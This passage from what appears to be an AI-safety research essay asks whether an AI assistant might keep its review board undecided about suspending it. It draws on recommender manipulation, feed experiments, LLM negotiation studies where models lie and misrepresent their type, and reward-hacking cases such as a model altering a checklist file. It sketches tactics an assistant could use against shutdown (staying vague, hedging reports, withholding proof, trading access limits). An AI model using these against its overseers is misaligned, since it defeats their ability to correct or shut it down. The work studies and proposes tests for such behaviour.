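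| How the chosen items score | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes developed from random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The safeguards made that value positive but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. They worked almost as well when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which is all a real platform would have.

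The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to make users more predictable when that is achievable and makes them more profitable. It cannot show that these conditions hold for real users, because Carroll and colleagues built the profitable regions into the environment and acknowledge choosing a setting in which the incentive would have an effect. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a similar simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh built in the assumption that exposure to opposing views polarizes people.

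A recommender may not need to plan ahead to change users' tastes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people's tastes move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. A user's liking for an item runs from −1 to 1. If the platform keeps recommending one item that the user likes even slightly, her liking for it approaches 1. When each recommendation has a strength of 0.1 in their formula, a liking of 0.2 grows to 0.81 after 20 recommendations and to more than 0.99 after 50. This makes maximizing ratings almost trivial. Dean and Morgenstern are more interested in keeping tastes where they started, and they show that a suitable mixture of items can roughly do this if the available content is varied enough.

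Models of attention and models of changing taste make different predictions because users leave for different reasons in each. In models of attention, the user leaves once she has made up her mind, so the platform gains by delaying her decision. In models of changing taste, she stays as long as she enjoys the content, so the platform profits more if her taste is settled and predictable. This second case is closer to entrenchment than to near indifference.

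In all these models, the platform knows which content it wants to promote. Dean and Morgenstern's formula can be used to work out what would change if it did not. Suppose there are two kinds of content, and liking one implies nothing about liking the other. A user whose taste lies midway between them likes each at 0.71. A user wholly devoted to the first likes it at 1 and the second at 0. Recommending the second kind to the devoted user will never change this, because tastes in this model do not respond to items that people neither like nor dislike. If the platform is equally likely to want to promote either kind next year, the expected initial liking for the promoted kind is 0.71 for the midway user and 0.5 for the devoted one. The platform could also bring the midway user's liking close to 1 for whichever kind it chose.

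A platform unsure which kind of content it will want would have a reason to keep users' tastes unsettled, as the indifference hypothesis predicts for beliefs. But if it were more than 71% sure, a devoted user would have a higher starting value than one with unsettled tastes. An experimenter could test this by training recommenders in a simulation like Carroll and colleagues', where some recommenders learn only halfway through which content earns a reward.

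### Field experiments on real feeds

The simulations date from 2021 and 2022. Researchers have since changed what real users see and measured their attitudes afterward, but the results do not fully fit either kind of model.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active US users of X. The researchers paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald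 Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative political activists, and users kept following those activists after returning to the chronological feed. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that the accounts people follow affect their politics. In that experiment, young adults given an incentive to follow progressive-minded video creators moved left on policy and became more politically engaged.

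One would expect entrenchment to produce an effect that outlasts its cause. Gauthier and colleagues also infer that views of the investigations into Trump changed mostly among his more loyal supporters, which suggests that the feed moved people who already leaned that way further from the middle. But the feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence, which would explain some of the asymmetry.

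The largest of these experiments is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). A browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Five alternative algorithms promoted content such as posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that challenged political stereotypes, and news from reliable sources. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

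If engagement depended on hostile and settled opinions, these algorithms should have reduced use of the platforms. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, but the results suggest that the most engaging state of mind varies between platforms. That makes a general pull toward either indecision or certainty less likely.

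Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram mostly found no effect. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), showing users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources did not reduce polarized attitudes. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalizing a ranking and rewarding engagement together made audiences more polarized and led them to more extreme content. This comes closer to testing the ranking's objective, since the experimenters chose what the ranking rewarded. On X, outsiders can measure the feed's effects but cannot tell which part of its design causes them.

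Researchers can't tell from average opinions and feelings toward parties whether people became less certain or easier to predict, because an average can stay the same while half the users become more certain and half less certain. Stray and colleagues collected 84 million clicks, likes and other actions, which researchers could use to check whether users became easier to predict. If ordinary feeds make users more settled, a program trained on each user's past choices should get better over the months at predicting the choices of people with ordinary feeds, and should improve less for people whose feeds the experimenters changed. To test for indecision, researchers would need to ask people how sure they are and then measure how much evidence it takes to change their minds.

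### How far a user resembles an overseer

Like a user of a recommender system, a review board receives a stream of information from a system with its own objective and can end the relationship. Hébert and Zhong's result means that the board's freedom to stop reading an assistant's reports would not by itself make those reports more useful.

But users seldom correct the system. Leaving X does not change its algorithm, and users who stay can do little more than adjust the settings. At the start of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Each user's clicks help train the recommender, but they are a tiny part of its data. The board can vote to suspend the assistant, so an assistant has much more to gain from what its board believes than a platform has from what any one user believes.

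The two systems also have different objectives. In models of attention, the platform's objective is the user's time, whatever she decides. The assistant in the indifference hypothesis aims for a particular decision eventually, and the board's attention may even be a disadvantage if it leads to an audit. So even strong evidence that platforms keep users undecided would show only that software can produce indecision, not that an assistant would do so for the reason the hypothesis proposes.

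Competition among information providers protects users. Saeedi and colleagues describe a model by Knoepfle (2020) in which several providers compete for one person's attention, and she gets all the information in the shortest possible time. A laboratory could do the same by asking several assistants to report on one question. This would help less if the assistants were copies of one system, since they might all benefit from the same delay.

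Perhaps the most important difference between a recommender system and a board's AI assistant is how each could learn to exploit people's indecision. Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, to learn and check how tastes change, and a real platform can observe millions of people. A board that votes every quarter gives its assistant only 40 decisions in ten years, too few to discover by trial and error that a wavering board is useful. An assistant that kept its board undecided would more likely have worked out the advantage by reasoning, or learned it in training from many other people's judgments.

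## What negotiating agents and assistants trained on approval do

AI systems that negotiate or are trained on people's ratings can learn by trial and error over thousands of attempts, far more than a review board's assistant would get.

### Offers that leave the other side indifferent

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst deal that is still as good as no deal. Suppose a seller will take no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price in between makes both better off, and their gains add up to $10,000.

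In an ultimatum game, one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. A buyer who makes the offer does best at $225,000, which leaves the seller indifferent between selling and keeping the house. A seller who makes the offer does best at $235,000, which leaves the buyer indifferent. In practice, the offer may need to be slightly more generous. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *PieArena*, a large comparison of negotiating models, that an indifferent party may walk away because of risk, effort or concern for its reputation.

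In Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If each round cuts each side's gain by 10%, a buyer who goes first should offer $229,737, which gives the seller a gain of $4,737. If the seller refused, he could propose a price next round that gained him $5,263, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to $4,737. He is therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing, and he accepts.

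The seller in the ultimatum game is indifferent between a deal and no deal. In Rubinstein's model, he much prefers the deal he is offered to no deal, and is indifferent only between accepting it now and making a counteroffer. This is like the board that can wait before deciding on a shutdown. In both games the proposer is extracting surplus, as the prosecutor does, and has no use for flexibility.

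Negotiators also bring the other side to indifference, but they do it by changing the terms of the deal and, unlike the prosecutor, need not change beliefs. An assistant could do the same. Suppose the board would suspend the assistant if it put the chance of a fault above 20%, and it currently puts that chance at 30%. If the assistant accepts limits on its access that cut the harm of an undetected fault from 4 to about 2.3, the board's threshold rises to 30%. The board's estimate has not changed, but it is now indifferent because its expected loss is 0.7 whether it renews or suspends.

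Indifference of this kind usually ends as soon as the other side signs, whereas the indifference hypothesis is about an agent that tries to keep the decision open.

### Staying uncommitted

Some negotiators do want to keep their options open. A company talking to three suppliers may avoid committing to any of them until it knows what it will need. The best-documented case of this tactic is probably that of Cosimo de' Medici, a banker who came to control Florence. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) studied his rise using records of marriages, business dealings, loans and other ties among the city's leading families.

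Cosimo almost never gave a public speech and held public office only briefly. When people begged him to act, he typically ended the meeting with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Padgett and Ansell call this style "robust action" and say its point was to preserve his options in a future nobody could foresee, while rivals tried to narrow them.

His supporters came from two groups with opposed interests. Some were old patrician families tied to the Medici by marriage, and others were "new men", from families only recently admitted to public office, who did business with the Medici. Each group could find good evidence that he was really on its side, and the two seldom met privately to compare that evidence. Vagueness alone would not have worked, because shrewd Florentines would have figured out his interests anyway.

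His opponents, the oligarchs, had no such freedom. Wars between 1424 and 1433 brought ruinous taxes, and Medici allies were blocking the oligarchs' legislation. The oligarchs exiled Cosimo. When the lottery for public office then favored his supporters, the oligarchs called out troops to seize the government. Neutral families joined the demand for his return, and he came back in 1434 as the city's savior.

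This fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to, because Cosimo kept himself uncommitted, while his opponents became committed and therefore predictable. Padgett and Ansell compare this to chess and go, where a strong player forces the opponent into a clear plan without revealing their own. The neutral families come closest to being undecided overseers, but Padgett and Ansell explain their choice mainly by the oligarchs' aggression, which looked self-interested. They also doubt that Cosimo set out to take over the state, and leave open how much of the result he intended.

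An assistant could copy Cosimo by never telling the board whether it favored renewal. If it later argued for suspension, nobody could accuse it of reversing itself, so it would risk less credibility. It could then steer the board more easily without having moved the board's estimate. An agent that values flexibility might therefore start by keeping its own position vague, which is easier than keeping other people undecided and much harder to object to.

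### Models at the bargaining table

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the early landmark, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side was given only its own values for the items. The networks first imitated 5,808 conversations between people and then practiced against a fixed copy trained only to imitate. Although nobody had designed them to, some of them feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later.

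That trick misleads the partner about what the agent wants, but the agent's own aim doesn't change. Researchers still use the game, and *IB-RL* (2026) gives an agent a strong reason to reach a deal. It instructs the agent to prefer a moderate score to no deal, and to walk away only after repeated attempts have failed or if the other side's demands leave it almost nothing.

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models on scenarios adapted from business-school courses, such as negotiating a job offer or the price of a property, and collected more than 25,000 transcripts. AI judges counted lies and scored each negotiator's reputation from transcripts that did not identify the models. Grok-4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages and Gemini-3-Pro told about 40.

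Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get better results. In 3,270 deals that covered several issues, a model's share of the gains was 1.9 percentage points higher for every additional 0.58 lies per message relative to its opponent. Its share was 1.8 points lower for every additional 0.08 of relative reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps just because generous negotiators make a good impression. The analysis leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show whether lying caused any deals to fall through.

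These figures probably understate how much a board's assistant would lose by lying, because the board votes every quarter and can remember what the assistant told it last time. But many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 to 50 lies per 100 messages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rest on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs or rival quotes. A board that could not check its assistant's claims would be in a similar position.

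Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller negotiate the quantity of a product and the payment for it. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the seller considers the two equally likely. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. A buyer with high demand can gain by posing as one with low demand, because the seller would otherwise ask for more.

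More capable buyers misrepresented their type more often. An AI classifier that read the buyers' messages and private reasoning judged that the most capable models posed as the other type in 11.1% of turns, the middle group in 6.9% and the weakest in 4.5%. Buyers with high demand did it in 13.8% of turns, compared with 1.3% for those with low demand, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts more of it when delay is costly for the buyer, but the models did it less in that case.

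If a trusting seller falls for the imitation, they become convinced that demand is low. A seller who knows that both types would say the same thing learns nothing from the message and stays at 50%. In that second case, the buyer has kept the seller maximally uncertain, but only because it always wants a lower price.

The same study found negotiators faking near indifference. In 14% of turns, the classifier judged that a model had presented terms as barely worth accepting when its private reasoning showed a substantial gain. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no human annotators validated them. A review board might well mislead an assistant in a similar way, exaggerating how close the board was to suspending it in order to get more tests.

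Concealment, by contrast, usually makes the other side more confident, because a seller who hides a fault wants the buyer to have no doubts about the car. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had models sell a used car whose failing transmission would cost about $6,000 to replace. A monitoring model flagged between 83 and 179 concealments per 100 sales, depending on the models. The sellers had instructions to hide the fault, so these counts are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. Some of the flags were also wrong, including 10 of the 60 that the researchers checked.

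### How close the other side came to indifference

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides partial evidence from final prices in the house sale described above. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides in 100 sales. For two of the models, the median price was exactly $225,000, the seller's minimum, so the typical seller ended up indifferent between selling and not selling. Pairs of people settled at $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits.

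The table shows this result alongside comparable ones from the other two studies. A side that gets 0% of the gains is indifferent between the deal and no deal. The house prices are medians and the other figures are averages.

| Negotiators | Side that gained less | Its share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people, house sale | Neither | 50% |
| GPT-5 and trained business students, property sale | Students | 40% |
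| GPT-4.1-nano with itself, house sale | Seller | 35% |
| o4-mini with itself, house sale | Seller | 13% |
| Qwen3-Max with itself, supply contract | Seller | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with itself, house sale | Seller | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with itself, house sale | Seller | 0% |

The bottom rows reflect weak bargaining by sellers rather than skilled extraction by buyers. Shah and colleagues report that sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions, and that buyers opened at that price whatever the circumstances. Even when the seller had a strong alternative to this sale, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000. Qwen3-Max also seems to be a weak seller, keeping only 27% of the gains against buyers from other companies. So a party can end up indifferent because it bargains badly, much as an overseer can drift to a threshold through its own errors.

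GPT-5 did better than the students on price but left them with two-fifths of the gains. Liang and Xu's models also split the gains less unequally than theory predicts. A buyer who stood to lose a lot from delay should have received about 13% of the gains when facing a patient seller, but received 40%. A seller in the same position should have kept about 9%, but kept 29%. These models left weak counterparts well above the predicted point of indifference, perhaps because the models tended toward even splits.

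All of these measurements come from the end of the negotiation. The hypothesis is about how close a counterpart is to accepting or refusing during the talks, and none of the studies reports that. A final price is not enough to tell whether an agent kept the other side nearly ready to sign for several rounds.

A more basic problem is that these experiments don't test the hypothesis, which makes a prediction only when premise 3 holds. Premise 3 failed because every agent knew from the start how much each outcome would be worth to it. A proper test would give a buyer two possible projects and reveal only in round six which one it would carry out, so that until then it would not know whether it wanted the seller's goods. After every message, the experimenters could privately ask the seller for the lowest price it would accept at that moment. It would be evidence for the hypothesis if buyers who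 were waiting for news kept sellers closer both to signing and to leaving than buyers who already knew their project.

### Assistants trained on ratings

Developers train many assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The overseer in this case is the rater, whose decision is the rating they give.

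Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a simple account of what training on approval rewards. The true value of a model's work is the sum of the features it has, each weighted by how much the person rating it cares about that feature. The rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features the person believes are there.

Suppose a rater values each working function in a program at 2 and each hidden bug at −3. An assistant can write five functions with two bugs, or spend time checking and write four functions with none. The first program is worth 4 and the second 8. But a rater who misses both bugs will give the first program 10 and the second 8, so training will favor the buggy one. In this example the incentive disappears once the rater catches more than a third of the bugs.

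Lang and Forré describe several cases of this kind from earlier work. In 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes stayed in front of it, and evaluators watching on video thought it had succeeded. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed a language model altering a file so that a checklist looked complete to a simulated evaluator. The same year, Wen and colleagues found that models could lead people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and code. Wen and colleagues' study is the most relevant to a review board because the judges were real people and the tasks were ordinary.

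In each case the evaluator came to believe that the work had gone well, as one would expect when the agent always wants the same verdict. A model in this kind of training never scores higher because a rater disapproved, so it has no reason to preserve the option of making the rater disapprove.

Raters can score answers or choose between them, and both methods reward the model for moving raters away from indifference. In Lang and Forré's formula, a given increase in the rater's belief in a good feature raises the score by the same amount whether the rater was doubtful before or nearly sure, so there is no threshold for the model to stop at. If raters instead choose the better of two answers, one that convinces them will win nearly always, compared with about half the time for one that leaves them torn.

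Flattery would work a little differently, because it doesn't require the rater to believe anything false about the work. A rater who enjoys agreement may know exactly what the assistant wrote and still score it too highly. But flattery also pushes the rater toward approval, and the assistant gains nothing from leaving the rater in doubt.

Approval training does not necessarily produce entrenchment in the full sense. A rater who judges an answer once never gets later news about it, so the model gains nothing by making the favorable opinion last and learns to win the next judgment. An assistant with that habit would try to get the review board's estimate below 20% before each vote, but might not try to keep it there afterward.

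Repeated reviews could teach an assistant a different habit. Suppose a reviewer scores a project twice, and a cautious report earns 6 each time. A report that overstates success earns 9 at the first review. At the second, it earns 9 again if the reviewer hasn't found the failure, but only 1 if the reviewer has. Overstating therefore earns more in total if the chance of discovery is below 75%. Above 75%, the assistant does better to hedge, which leaves the reviewer unsure.

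An assistant that hedges to avoid blame might look from the outside like one that is preserving its options. But it would have no reason to hedge once it had solid proof of success, whereas an assistant that wanted to keep its reviewer undecided would sometimes hold back that proof.

Lang and Forré propose that developers estimate what a rater believed the model did and reward that, instead of what it actually did. If a rater praised the robot hand because it seemed to hold the ball, training should reward holding the ball. Their work is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. But measuring those beliefs would also be useful here, because a score alone does not show how sure a rater was.

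A study could ask the same raters for their verdict and their confidence in it over many rounds of training. Ordinary approval training should make them more confident of success. If the model is learning to mislead them, their confidence should rise faster than their accuracy. Jones and colleagues recorded their students' confidence, but the AI adviser in those experiments was not learning from the answers.

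The experimenters could then change the model's goal. In some tasks, a rejection might earn the model extra time and a higher final score, but the model would find out only after submitting its first report. A model that only seeks approval would write the same first report in these tasks as in the others. A model that had learned to value a rater whose mind can still be changed would write a report that left the rater less sure, even when it had enough evidence to settle the question.
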